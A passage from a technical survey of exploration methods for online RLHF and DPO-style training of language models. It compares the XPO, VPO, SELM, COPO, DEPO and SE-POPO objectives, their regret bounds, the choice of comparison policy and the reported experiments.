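$$J^*(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

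The reward function has disappeared from the right side. The reference policy is fixed, so its part is a constant, and the whole objective becomes

$$\min_\pi\;\Big\{\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

In the earlier example, the reference policy writes an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts and an ordinary one otherwise, with $\beta=0.1$. If the ordinary answer's reward is zero and no rater has compared the two answers, the labels fit any estimate of the excellent answer's reward. If the estimate is 0, the best policy still writes the ordinary answer 99.9% of the time, and $J^*$ is 0. If the estimate is 1, the best policy writes the ordinary answer only 4.3% of the time, and $J^*$ is $-0.1\log(0.043/0.999)$, or 0.31. The bonus favours the estimate with the higher $J^*$, so in the next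 round the policy usually writes the excellent answer.

An estimate of 2 would make $J^*$ even higher, and no label rules it out until a rater has seen the answer. The theorems about these methods therefore assume that rewards lie within a fixed range.

SELM starts from a different optimistic term but reaches almost the same objective as VPO. The term is the reward of the best policy's response, minus the KL penalty and the reward of a response from the reference policy. Subtracting the reference response's reward cancels the unknown constant, and the result is VPO's objective with the reference policy as the calibration policy.

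### XPO's objective and its guarantee

In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy and a comparison response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy, and a rater labels the pair. After $t$ rounds, the new policy is

$$\pi^{(t+1)}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\left\{\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}\right)\right\},$$

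where $\Pi$ is the set of policies under consideration. The second sum is the DPO loss. The first sum rewards the policy for making the comparison responses less likely. Computing it takes almost no extra work, because the developers have already collected those responses and DPO already needs their probabilities.

Lowering these probabilities is a form of optimism because a DPO policy's probabilities encode its reward estimates. The probabilities must add up to one, so making ordinary responses less likely makes others more likely, as if their rewards were higher. The policy then generates these other responses, and a rater compares them with ordinary ones. If the new responses keep losing, the DPO loss reverses the change.

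In Xie and colleagues' worst case for plain online DPO, the rater compares two copies of the ordinary response, so the DPO loss is the same for both available policies. XPO's first sum favours the policy that produces the ordinary response less often, which makes the good response almost certain to appear in the next round.

Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ labels, with high probability, the best policy found so far, $\hat\pi$, satisfies

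$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

In this bound, $J$ is the true reward minus the KL penalty, $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, $V_{\max}$ limits the size of the policies' implied rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels. The bound has no factor that is exponential in $1/\beta$, unlike the number of labels online DPO needs in the worst case.

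The factor $C(\Pi)$ is the coverability,

$$C(\Pi)=\inf_{\mu}\,\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

Coverability measures how well a single policy $\mu$ could collect data for every policy in $\Pi$ if it were designed by someone who knew them all. It is the largest factor by which any policy in $\Pi$ writes some response more often than $\mu$ does. With two policies it is at most 2, because $\mu$ can imitate each of them half the time. With a thousand policies that each always write a different response, it is 1,000, but if they all choose among the same five responses with different probabilities, it is at most 5.

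Coverability therefore measures how varied the candidate policies are, whereas the coverage coefficient depends on the reference policy. In the example with the excellent answer, the coverage coefficient is about 960, but coverability is at most 2 because there are only two responses.

The number of labels the guarantee requires grows with the square of its factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$. The square, $e^{4R_{\max}}$, is 55 for a reward range of 1 and about $2\times10^{17}$ for a range of 10. SE-POPO later avoided this exponential growth, which Xie and colleagues had considered an unavoidable result of the Bradley-Terry model. VPO's bound is worse in another respect because it contains a factor of $e^{2C+C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the rewards. This factor is about 160,000 when $C=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

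The second weakness is that the theorem assumes each round finds the exact minimum. Xie and colleagues point out that the objective isn't convex even for simple policies, and they expect it to become harder to minimise as β shrinks.

A simple case shows what can go wrong. Suppose the policy has a separate score for every response, and a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient of the bonus then pushes each score up, on average, in proportion to

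$$\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy and the push from the bonus is zero. Later, the push favours responses that the policy already writes more often than the reference policy did. Gradient training therefore mostly amplifies changes that the labels have started, and it does little for a good response that the policy still writes only one time in a thousand. In a real network, shared parameters can spread the effect to similar responses.

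The theorem offered for SELM's exploration bonus doesn't show that the bonus separates promising untried responses from bad ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that the bonus explores selectively because it lowers the probability of responses with low implied rewards. Their theorem defines a policy that concentrates on those low-reward responses, but substituting the formula for the implied reward into this definition gives the reference policy, so the theorem restates the objective.

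### Can the bonus push the policy back towards the reference?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these bonuses does not produce optimism. By their definition, an optimistic bonus must most strongly encourage responses that earlier policies rarely wrote. They claim that adding $J^*(r)$ to the reward-fitting objective has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty, and that it pulls the policy back to the reference policy under several other penalties.

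Their proof for the KL penalty replaces the reward with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The bonus for a prompt then becomes

$$\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log 1=0.$$

The algebra is correct, but the replacement also fixes the constant that comparisons cannot determine. It sets $Z(x)$ to 1, which makes the bonus, $\beta\log Z(x)$, zero for every policy. VPO and SELM fix the constant differently, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

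The results for other penalties depend on the same choice. Suppose instead that the reference policy's responses have an average reward of zero. The reference policy has no penalty, so its value is also zero. The best policy can't have a lower value, so $J^*$ is never negative, and it is zero only if the reference policy is the best one. The bonus is therefore smallest at the reference policy and favors moving away from it under any of these penalties.

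Li and colleagues accept that the earlier methods work in practice and attribute this to adaptations such as SELM's subtraction. They are also right that VPO's implementation departs from its theory. The theory requires responses from a calibration policy with a fixed distribution, but the implementation uses rejected responses, which change with the policy and the labels.

Their remedy is a family of bonuses. Under the usual KL penalty, each bonus averages a function of $\pi(y\mid x)$ over the reference policy's responses, and that function falls as $\pi(y\mid x)$ rises. They test $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$. Choosing $-\log\pi$ gives the bonus in SELM and XPO, so the family includes the methods they criticise. The family also has versions for other penalties.

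Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't make preferred ones less likely. The functions differ greatly in scale, so the researchers set the bonus's weight by comparing its size with that of the main loss. Results were stable when the bonus was between a hundredth and a millionth the size of the main loss.

As intended, the trained policies wrote more responses to which the reference policy assigned low probability. But overall variety hardly changed. With plain training, 27.0% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 26.9% to 27.4% with the new bonuses.

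All these methods use the reference policy to decide what counts as new. This test becomes less accurate as labels accumulate, because a response can still be rare under the reference policy after raters have compared many similar ones. Gibberish is also rare under the reference policy, but more labels aren't needed to establish that it is bad.

### Counting what the data already contain

COPO, from Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, bases the bonus on how often similar responses have appeared in the collected data. Its objective is

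$$\max_\pi\;\left\{-\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]\right\},$$

where $N(x,y)$ is the number of times the response has appeared and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\lambda=1$, a new response earns a bonus of 1, a response that has appeared three times earns 0.5, and one that has appeared 99 times earns 0.1.

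Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so exact counts would nearly always be zero. COPO instead estimates counts with a small network on top of the language model, using a 2023 method from Lobel and colleagues. Each time a response appears in the data, it gets a new set of random targets, each +1 or −1, and the network is trained to predict them. The network can fit the targets exactly if the response has appeared only once, but after $N$ appearances the best prediction for each target is the average of its $N$ values, and the square of that average has an expected value of $1/N$. Small outputs therefore indicate a high count. Similar responses produce similar outputs, so a paraphrase of a familiar answer doesn't count as new.

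The bonus derives from a theory that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under this assumption, Bai, Zhang and colleagues prove that optimism with an explicit uncertainty term has a total regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. They then turn the uncertainty term into a count by treating each prompt-response pair as a separate feature.

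The count doesn't record which responses a response was compared with. If a good response has won 99 comparisons with a very bad one, its count is high and its bonus is low, but nobody knows how it ranks among other good responses. The regret bound also doesn't cover the network that estimates the counts.

COPO averages its bonus over the current policy's own responses, whereas XPO uses responses from the fixed reference policy. COPO's bonus therefore reflects what the policy currently generates, but, like a selection rule, it can only affect responses that the policy samples.

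### A bonus for poorly covered directions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues measure coverage by pairs instead of single responses. In their method, DEPO, a frozen language model turns each response into a list of 512 numbers. The difference between the two lists in a pair is a vector $\psi$, which describes how the responses differ. The bonus for the pair is

$$b=w\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^{\top},$$

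where the sum runs over all past pairs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $w$ is a weight. The matrix $V$ grows in every direction in which past pairs differed, and its inverse shrinks in the same directions, which makes the bonus small there.

Two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose the first coordinate is clarity and the second is the use of an analogy, and let $\lambda=1$. In 99 past pairs the responses differed only in clarity, so $\psi=(1,0)$, and in three pairs they differed only in the use of an analogy, so $\psi=(0,1)$. Then

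$$V=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad V^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table gives the square root for three possible new pairs, before and after the rater labels one more pair whose responses differ only in whether they use an analogy. That label changes the 4 in $V$ to 5.

| The new pair differs in | $\psi$ | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | (1, 0) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
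| Use of an analogy | (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.447 |
| Both | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.357 | 0.321 |

The formula also detects gaps that separate counts of each feature would miss. Suppose that in 50 past pairs, the clearer response was always the one with the analogy, so $\psi=(0.7,0.7)$ every time. Both features varied in every pair, but the labels don't show which one raters care about because the two always varied together. For another such pair, the square root is 0.14. For a pair in which one response is clearer and the other has the analogy, $\psi=(0.7,-0.7)$ and the square root is 0.99. A label for this pair would help show which feature raters care about.

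In theory, DEPO uses the bonus as follows. The current policy writes a response $y$, a comparison policy writes $y'$, and training maximises the DPO objective plus $\alpha$ times the average of

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+b\right).$$

This is an optimistic estimate of the chance that $y$ beats $y'$. The policy can raise it by generating responses that differ from the comparison responses in poorly covered directions.

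Zhang, Tang and colleagues prove a regret bound for this version and present it as an improvement for tasks with varied responses, but its exploration term is no smaller than the usual one, ignoring other factors. With $d$ features, the term is $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ instead of the usual $d\sqrt T$ if the average squared difference between responses is at least $\gamma$ in every direction. The theorem also assumes that $\psi$ has a length of at most 1, so the average squared differences in all $d$ directions add up to at most 1. This means $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$, so $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ is at least $d\sqrt T$.

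### What the implementations leave out

The theoretical version of DEPO needs fresh responses from the policy throughout training, which takes a lot of time. Zhang, Tang and colleagues therefore compute the bonus on stored pairs, using

$$\alpha\sum_s\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'_s\mid x_s)}+b_s\right).$$

As printed, this formula has a plus sign before the comparison response's log-ratio, where the theoretical version has a minus. The plus sign would make the comparison responses more likely, which is the opposite of what XPO does. It is probably a misprint, because the similar bonus in SE-POPO has a minus sign.

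Correcting the sign leaves a more serious problem. With stored pairs, $b_s$ is fixed, so the policy can't change it by writing a different response. It affects training only through the slope of the sigmoid, which determines the size of each update. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, and the log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so a larger $b_s$ makes the first updates smaller.

In practice, the difference in push is tiny. Zhang, Tang and colleagues set $w$ so that a typical past pair has a bonus of about 0.02. In the two-dimensional example, the pair that differs in clarity then gets a bonus of 0.02, and the pair that differs in the use of an analogy gets 0.10. The less explored second pair gets a push about 0.2% weaker than the first. The researchers reset $w$ as data accumulate, so the typical bonus stays near 0.02 instead of fading as uncertainty falls.

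They do report that DEPO's pairs were more varied. The ten directions with the most variation accounted for 59% of the total variation, compared with 69% for plain DPO and 62% for XPO. However, the same table puts DEPO's effective number of dimensions at 81% of the full 512. If ten directions account for 59% of the variation, that number can't exceed 29, or 6% of 512, so at least one of the two measures must be wrong. If the experiments used the stored-pair formula, the uncertainty term is also unlikely to have caused much of the difference.

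XPO needs no such substitution, since its comparison responses come from a fixed policy and remain valid samples from it. But its theorem describes an algorithm that updates the policy after every label, while Xie and colleagues ran three rounds with a large batch of pairs in each. The bonus could therefore influence only the labels in the second and third rounds. In the last update, the bonus still pushes the final model away from the reference policy's responses, but no labels are collected afterward to correct an overestimate.

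SELM departs further from its theory. After each round, it replaces the reference policy with the newest model. The KL penalty and the bonus then both measure distance from that model, so the policy can drift further from the original one each time. SELM also ranks each new response alongside two from an existing dataset and trains on the best and worst of the three. Zhang, Yu and colleagues prove their regret bound for a different algorithm, which is closer to XPO.

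Developers also have to choose the weight $\alpha$ in all these methods. XPO's theorem gives a formula for it, but the formula depends on the coverability, which developers don't know for a real language model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that SELM behaved much like plain iterative DPO when the weight was 0.0001, and that large weights made it too optimistic to work well. Finding a value in between takes more training runs, and if human raters have to judge the results, the search uses up some of the labels that exploration was meant to save.

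## Which model should supply the second response?

An exploration bonus changes what the policy writes, but each label compares two responses. How much developers learn about an unfamiliar response therefore also depends on the other response, and so on the model that writes it, called the comparison policy. Theorists have proved that exploration can fail with either of the two most common comparison policies, though the few experiments on the question favour one of them.

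The simplest choice is to sample both responses from the current policy, as plain iterative DPO and the theoretical version of VPO do. The two responses are then usually similar in quality, which makes the label informative. But if the policy has almost stopped producing some kind of response, raters will rarely see it in any pair.

XPO takes the second response from the fixed reference policy, as do Wu and colleagues in their algorithm without a bonus. These responses stay as varied as the starting model's, but also as weak, so they lose more comparisons as the policy improves. Using a recent version of the policy is a compromise, since it is only slightly weaker than the current one.

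Developers can also sample several responses from the current policy and send the rater the ones a reward model scores highest and lowest. This suits DPO if the reward model ranks the responses well, but like any selection rule, it can't find responses that the policy almost never generates.

### An optimistic policy that compares only bad responses

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that optimism can fail when both responses come from the optimistic policy. Their example applies VPO to a single prompt with three possible responses:

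| Response | True reward | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the calibration policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | more than 1/2 |
| B | 0 | 1/3 | less than 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | less than 1/4 |

VPO first draws two responses from the reference policy. With probability 4/9, neither is A, so the label gives no information about A. VPO's bonus makes the calibration policy's responses less likely, and that policy mostly writes A. Since no label conflicts with a low estimate for A, VPO assigns the lowest possible reward to A and the highest to B, C or both.

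Suppose the highest possible reward is 1 and $\beta=0.1$. The new policy then writes A at most once in about 22,000 attempts. The next pair almost certainly contains only B and C, so the estimate for A stays the same and the cycle repeats. The chance that A is missing from all of the first 11,000 pairs is about 16%. While A is missing, the policy is worse than the model it started from, which wrote A a third of the time.

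In general, if the highest possible reward $r_{\max}$ is at least $3\beta$, then with at least this probability the policy's value stays at least ½ below the best policy's until round $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$. Changing the weight of the bonus does not help. Uncertainty about how B and C compare with A drives exploration, but the rater only ever compares B and C with each other.

In this example, the calibration policy already writes the best response most of the time, but no rater sees its responses. VPO uses that policy only to fix the zero of the reward scale. Cen and colleagues implemented VPO differently from this example, applying the bonus to rejected responses. Those would be B or C here, so the bonus would make A more likely and the policy would escape the trap.

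### A fixed opponent that nearly always loses

One fix is to have the calibration policy write the second response. In the example above, raters would soon compare A with B or C, and the estimate for A would rise. Li and Yan regard XPO and SELM as versions of this fix that use the reference policy as the calibration policy. They show that the fix fails in a different way if the reference policy is weak.

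Their second example also has three responses, with rewards of 0, $r_{\max}-2$ and $r_{\max}$. With $r_{\max}=10$, the rewards are 0, 8 and 10, as in the earlier illustration of how little a comparison with a weak response reveals. The reference policy generates each of the two good responses with probability $1/\kappa$, and otherwise generates the bad one.

The optimistic policy quickly learns to write the two good responses, but each is nearly always compared with the bad one and nearly always wins. As long as neither has lost, the labels fit best when both have the highest possible reward, so the algorithm estimates both rewards at 10 and the policy writes each response half the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy would almost always write the better one, and the tie lowers the value by about 0.93.

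Suppose $\kappa=20{,}000$. The chance that nothing has disturbed this tie is about 56% after 2,000 rounds and 4% after 11,000.

Li and Yan's general result assumes that $\beta\le1$ and $\kappa\le e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1/64, the shortfall is at least 0.01 in every round from the second up to the smaller of $\kappa$ and $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}}$. These constants are small, but the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the reward range. A better proof therefore could not entirely remove the exponential factor from XPO's guarantee, because it is at least partly due to a weakness of this design.

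This failure is milder than the one with two bad responses. The policy's average reward rises from almost 0 to 9, and only the last step, from 9 to 10, takes too long. Both examples assume that responses are unrelated, so the learner can't use a label on one pair to learn about responses outside that pair. They also assume that the algorithm finds the exact optimum after every label.

### Comparing successive policies

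Li and Yan's remedy is to let the comparison policy improve along with the current one. Each round goes as follows.

1. The previous round's policy writes one response, and the current policy writes the other.
2. A rater labels the pair.
3. The algorithm estimates the rewards again with VPO's optimistic objective, but with the current policy as the calibration policy.
4. It adopts the policy that is best according to those estimates.

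The bonus in step 3 favours responses that might be much better than the current policy's. In the next round, the new policy writes one of these responses, and the policy it replaced writes the other response in the pair. The label therefore measures the uncertain difference between the two.

Taking the second response from the previous policy avoids both problems. Suppose the current policy mostly writes B, one of the two bad responses. The bonus raises the estimates for A and C, so the new policy writes one of them, and the rater compares it with B. In the other example, once two successive policies write the good responses, the rater often compares the response worth 10 with the one worth 8.

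For a single prompt with $K$ possible responses, Li and Yan prove that the total regret over $T$ rounds is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\Big(\tau+\kappa^{\beta}\,T^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}\Big)\,\mathrm{poly}(K,\,r_{\max},\,\log T).$$

Here $\mathrm{poly}$ is a polynomial. The numbers $\tau$ and $\kappa$ describe how well the reference policy matches the raters' preferences. Whenever the odds that one response beats another are at least $\tau$, the reference policy generates the better response at least $1/\kappa$ times as often as the worse one.

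A small β makes the bound much less sensitive to a poor reference policy. With $\kappa=20{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor $\kappa^\beta$ is only 2.7, whereas regret against the fixed weak opponent can grow in proportion to $\kappa$. However, progress is slower than under the usual $\sqrt T$ bounds, where halving the average shortfall takes 4 times as many labels. Here it takes about 4.3 times as many with $\beta=0.1$ and 8 times as many with $\beta=1$. Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm that avoids the exponential factors must have a similar slowdown.

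The polynomial also contains the number of possible responses. This is not a problem with three responses, but a language model can write so many that the bound is no longer useful. Li and Yan leave the extension to varied prompts for future work, and their paper contains no experiments.

### Replacing the opponent at intervals

SE-POPO, from Chen and colleagues, changes its comparison policy less often, only between training intervals. In the first interval, the reference policy generates the second response in every pair. At the end of each interval, the trained policy becomes the comparison policy for the next one.

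Within an interval, SE-POPO runs a simpler algorithm called POPO, whose bonus is the policy's estimated chance of beating the comparison policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}}$:

$$G(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}}}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

VPO and XPO are optimistic about rewards instead, which can be inferred less directly from labels than win probabilities can. Chen and colleagues prove that over $T$ rounds, POPO's average chance of beating the comparison policy falls short of the best policy's by roughly $\sqrt{d/T}$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a pair. They leave logarithmic factors and a term for the KL penalty out of this bound, and the reward range does not appear in it.

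A good win rate against a weak opponent guarantees some progress, but it doesn't make a policy nearly optimal. The table shows what happens if POPO's chance of winning is 10 percentage points below the best response's.

| Opponent's distance from the best reward | Best response's chance of winning | POPO's chance of winning | Reward gained over the opponent | Distance still left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
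| 10 | 99.995% | 90.0% | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.3% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 78.1% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 63.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the opponent is far below the best response in reward, even a rough result gains more than 1 unit, because the best response would win almost every time and a response only 1 unit better than the opponent would win just 73% of the time. If the opponent is 10 units below the best response, cutting the error in win rate from 10 percentage points to 1 would still leave the policy 5.4 units short. Making the improved policy the new opponent and gaining another unit or two takes fewer labels than continuing against the same opponent.

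If the comparison policy's reward rises by at least 1 unit in every interval, the policy comes within 1 unit of the best response after about $R_{\max}$ intervals, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. From then on, win rates give accurate estimates of reward. When the comparison policy is 1 unit behind, an error of 1 percentage point in the win rate corresponds to an error of only about 0.05 in reward.

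A policy can have a high average win rate and still produce some bad responses, so the proof tracks the share of the comparison policy's responses that are still too far from the best. The permitted distance shrinks by 1 in each interval. The final error in reward is roughly $R_{\max}^3\sqrt{d/T}$. One factor of $R_{\max}$ comes from converting win rates into rewards, another from adding up the errors of about $R_{\max}$ intervals, and the third from bad responses, each of which can lose up to $R_{\max}$ in reward.

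Getting this error below $\epsilon$ takes about $dR_{\max}^6/\epsilon^2$ labels in each interval. Over $R_{\max}$ intervals, the total is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, and the tilde means that the formula omits further logarithmic factors. For a range of 10, $R_{\max}^7$ is 10 million, compared with about $2\times10^{17}$ for the exponential factor in XPO's guarantee.

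$R_{\max}^7$ is smaller than the $e^{R_{\max}}$ growth in Li and Yan's example with the weak opponent only when the range exceeds about 21. At a gap of 21, the worse response would win less than once in a billion comparisons. The proof assumes that the chance of winning is a weighted sum of known features, although Chen and colleagues extend the result to a more general class of models. The proof also requires β to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$. With 10,000 labels in each interval, $1/\sqrt T$ is 0.01, but the experiments used $\beta=0.1$.

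The experiments also did not test the main idea, an opponent that stays fixed for an interval, because Chen and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy. To save computing time, they also dropped the half of the bonus that requires fresh responses from the policy, and they proved that this changes little when β is small.

### Experiments with different opponents

Two papers compare pairs of current responses with pairs that include a response from the starting model. Chen and colleagues used iterative DPO without a bonus. Zhang, Tang and colleagues used DEPO, but the stronger response in their mixed pairs came from the previous round's policy. Both report the trained model's win rate against the starting model and the average reward of its responses.

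| Method | Source of the two responses | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 2 | Average reward, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Current policy, current policy | 87.0% | 91.2% | −3.35 | −0.02 |
| Plain DPO | Current policy, starting model | 86.8% | 89.4% | −4.09 | −2.63 |
| DEPO | Current policy, current policy | 88.6% | 92.5% | −2.84 | 0.21 |
| DEPO | Previous policy, starting model | 87.8% | 91.7% | −4.09 | −2.63 |

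In Chen and colleagues' table, the two third-round rewards for plain DPO are swapped, almost certainly by mistake. Their main results give −0.02 for the same method when both responses come from the current model, and they describe the mixed pairs as the ones that stopped helping.

The win rates differ by less than 2 points, but the third-round rewards differ by 2.6 for plain DPO and 2.8 for DEPO. A win rate counts narrow and large wins over the starting model equally, so it barely rises when the policy improves further on prompts where it already wins. The choice of opponent also affected reward much more than the exploration bonus did, since no bonus in the same two papers raised the third-round reward by more than about 0.7 over plain DPO.

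In the third round, the average reward rose by 1.46 with mixed pairs and by 3.33 with two responses from the current policy. Chen and colleagues conclude that mixed pairs teach a policy to beat the starting model but not to improve any further, which is too strong given the 1.46 gain.

The DEPO results may not be independent evidence. Their rewards for mixed pairs match Chen and colleagues' to the second decimal place in both rounds, although the methods and the win rates differ. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the DEPO table may reuse the earlier numbers. In both papers, the reward model that scored the responses had also labelled the training pairs.

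### Why theory and experiment disagree

Xie and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds against taking both responses from the current policy. A policy that has settled on one response would keep comparing it with itself, and Li and Yan's example with responses A, B and C shows that an optimistic bonus may not prevent this. Yet taking both responses from the current policy gave the best results in both experiments.

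One reason is that the policies in the experiments remained varied. In the theory, the algorithm moves straight to the exact optimum after each label, so a single uninformative pair can almost eliminate the best response. In the experiments, each update was a limited amount of gradient training on a large batch of prompts, so two samples from the updated model still differed. Because all responses depend on the same parameters, labels on some pairs also improved responses that no rater had seen.

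The theory and the experiments also measure different things. The theorems concern how long a policy takes to approach the best one possible, even if that means finding a response the starting model hardly ever writes, while the experiments measure the average reward after three rounds. A policy can get a high average reward by improving the kinds of response it already writes, and neither paper checks whether it missed a rare and much better kind.

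Using the starting model as the opponent gave poor results, which fits the theory better, but saturation may not fully explain them. When the third round began, the starting model still outscored the plain DPO policy on about 13% of prompts. In Li and Yan's example, by contrast, the weak opponent wins only about one in 3,000 comparisons even against the worse of the two good responses.

DPO may account for part of the difference. In mixed pairs, the rejected response usually comes from the starting model, so training mostly teaches the policy to avoid responses it is already less likely to write. He and colleagues got their worst results when the starting model's responses were always the rejected ones, though their data came from a single round. A method that trains a separate reward model on the labels might therefore be hurt less when a weak model supplies the second response.

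Neither experiment pairs the current policy with a recent earlier one. Li and Yan's theory recommends this pairing, and SE-POPO's schedule approximates it. The pairing would be hard to test with only three rounds, because in the second round the only earlier policy is the starting model.

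## How much feedback can exploration save?

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Several members of the Google DeepMind team had earlier tested rules for choosing pairs on a fixed Gemini Nano. This time they also trained the language model and changed much more than how they chose pairs, so exploration accounts for only part of the tenfold saving.

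### The experiment

Every run starts from a fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and uses up to 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and maths. The prompts come in batches of 64, and each prompt gets one label. The simulated rater is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human choices. As in the Gemini Nano experiment, it picks the winner of each pair at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model.

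While collecting labels, the policy picks each token at random from the five most likely, so that its responses to a prompt aren't all identical. In the final test on 1,000 held-out prompts, both the trained model and the starting model always take the most likely token. The win rate is the average, over these prompts, of the simulator's probability that the trained model's response would win. This is a stricter measure than counting the prompts on which the trained model scores higher. A model that was ahead by a reward of 2 on every prompt would have a win rate of 88%, while counting would give it 100%.

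### Four ways to use the labels

The researchers compared four methods.

| Method | Who writes the responses | When the policy changes | Which pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | After all the labels are in | Two random samples |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | After every 25,600 labels | Two random samples |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 labels | Two of 16 samples, at random |
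| Information-directed | The current policy | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 samples whose comparison is most uncertain |

Periodic training is iterative RLHF in large rounds. After each round, it retrains the reward model and policy from their starting points on all the labels collected so far. Shorter rounds give better results but require more retraining. The periodic method is the same as the offline method through the first 20,000 labels because it hasn't finished its first round by then.

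The online method avoids the cost by adjusting both models a little at a time. Each step goes as follows.

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the rater compares two of them, chosen at random.
2. The reward model learns from the 64 new labels.
3. The policy learns from two pairs per prompt: the one the rater saw, and the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.
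4. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, which no rater sees. It learns from the highest and lowest of these, and from the second-highest and second-lowest.

By 20,000 labels, the policy has changed more than 600 times. It has also generated 32 responses for every label, so the method saves raters' work but uses more computation per label.

The offline policy trains on random pairs of its own responses, while the online method trains on the best and worst of 16 responses. An advantage of the online method could therefore come partly from this choice of pairs, and not only from fresher labels.

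Using a separate reward model also avoids a problem with DPO, where the most useful pairs to label can be poor ones for training the policy. Here the rater can judge one pair while the policy learns mostly from others, because the reward model judges every pair the policy trains on. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the rater's labels. Their best attempt improved somewhat on offline training but fell well short of the online method.

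### A small positive term keeps training stable

For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the policy update without its penalty term is

$$\Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that $y$ wins. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more likely, and the bracket sets how far to go. Every pair appears in both orders. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\epsilon$ is zero, the better response gets a push of +0.4 and the worse one a push of −0.4.

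With $\epsilon=0$, online training went well for a while, and then the win rate collapsed. Keeping a policy from before the collapse or delaying the collapse with a lower learning rate both gave a worse final result. Asghari and colleagues instead made $\epsilon$ slightly positive, which they call an "affirmative nudge". With $\epsilon=0.05$, for example, the two pushes would be +0.45 and −0.35. With the nudge, the win rate did not collapse, and the learning rate could stay high.

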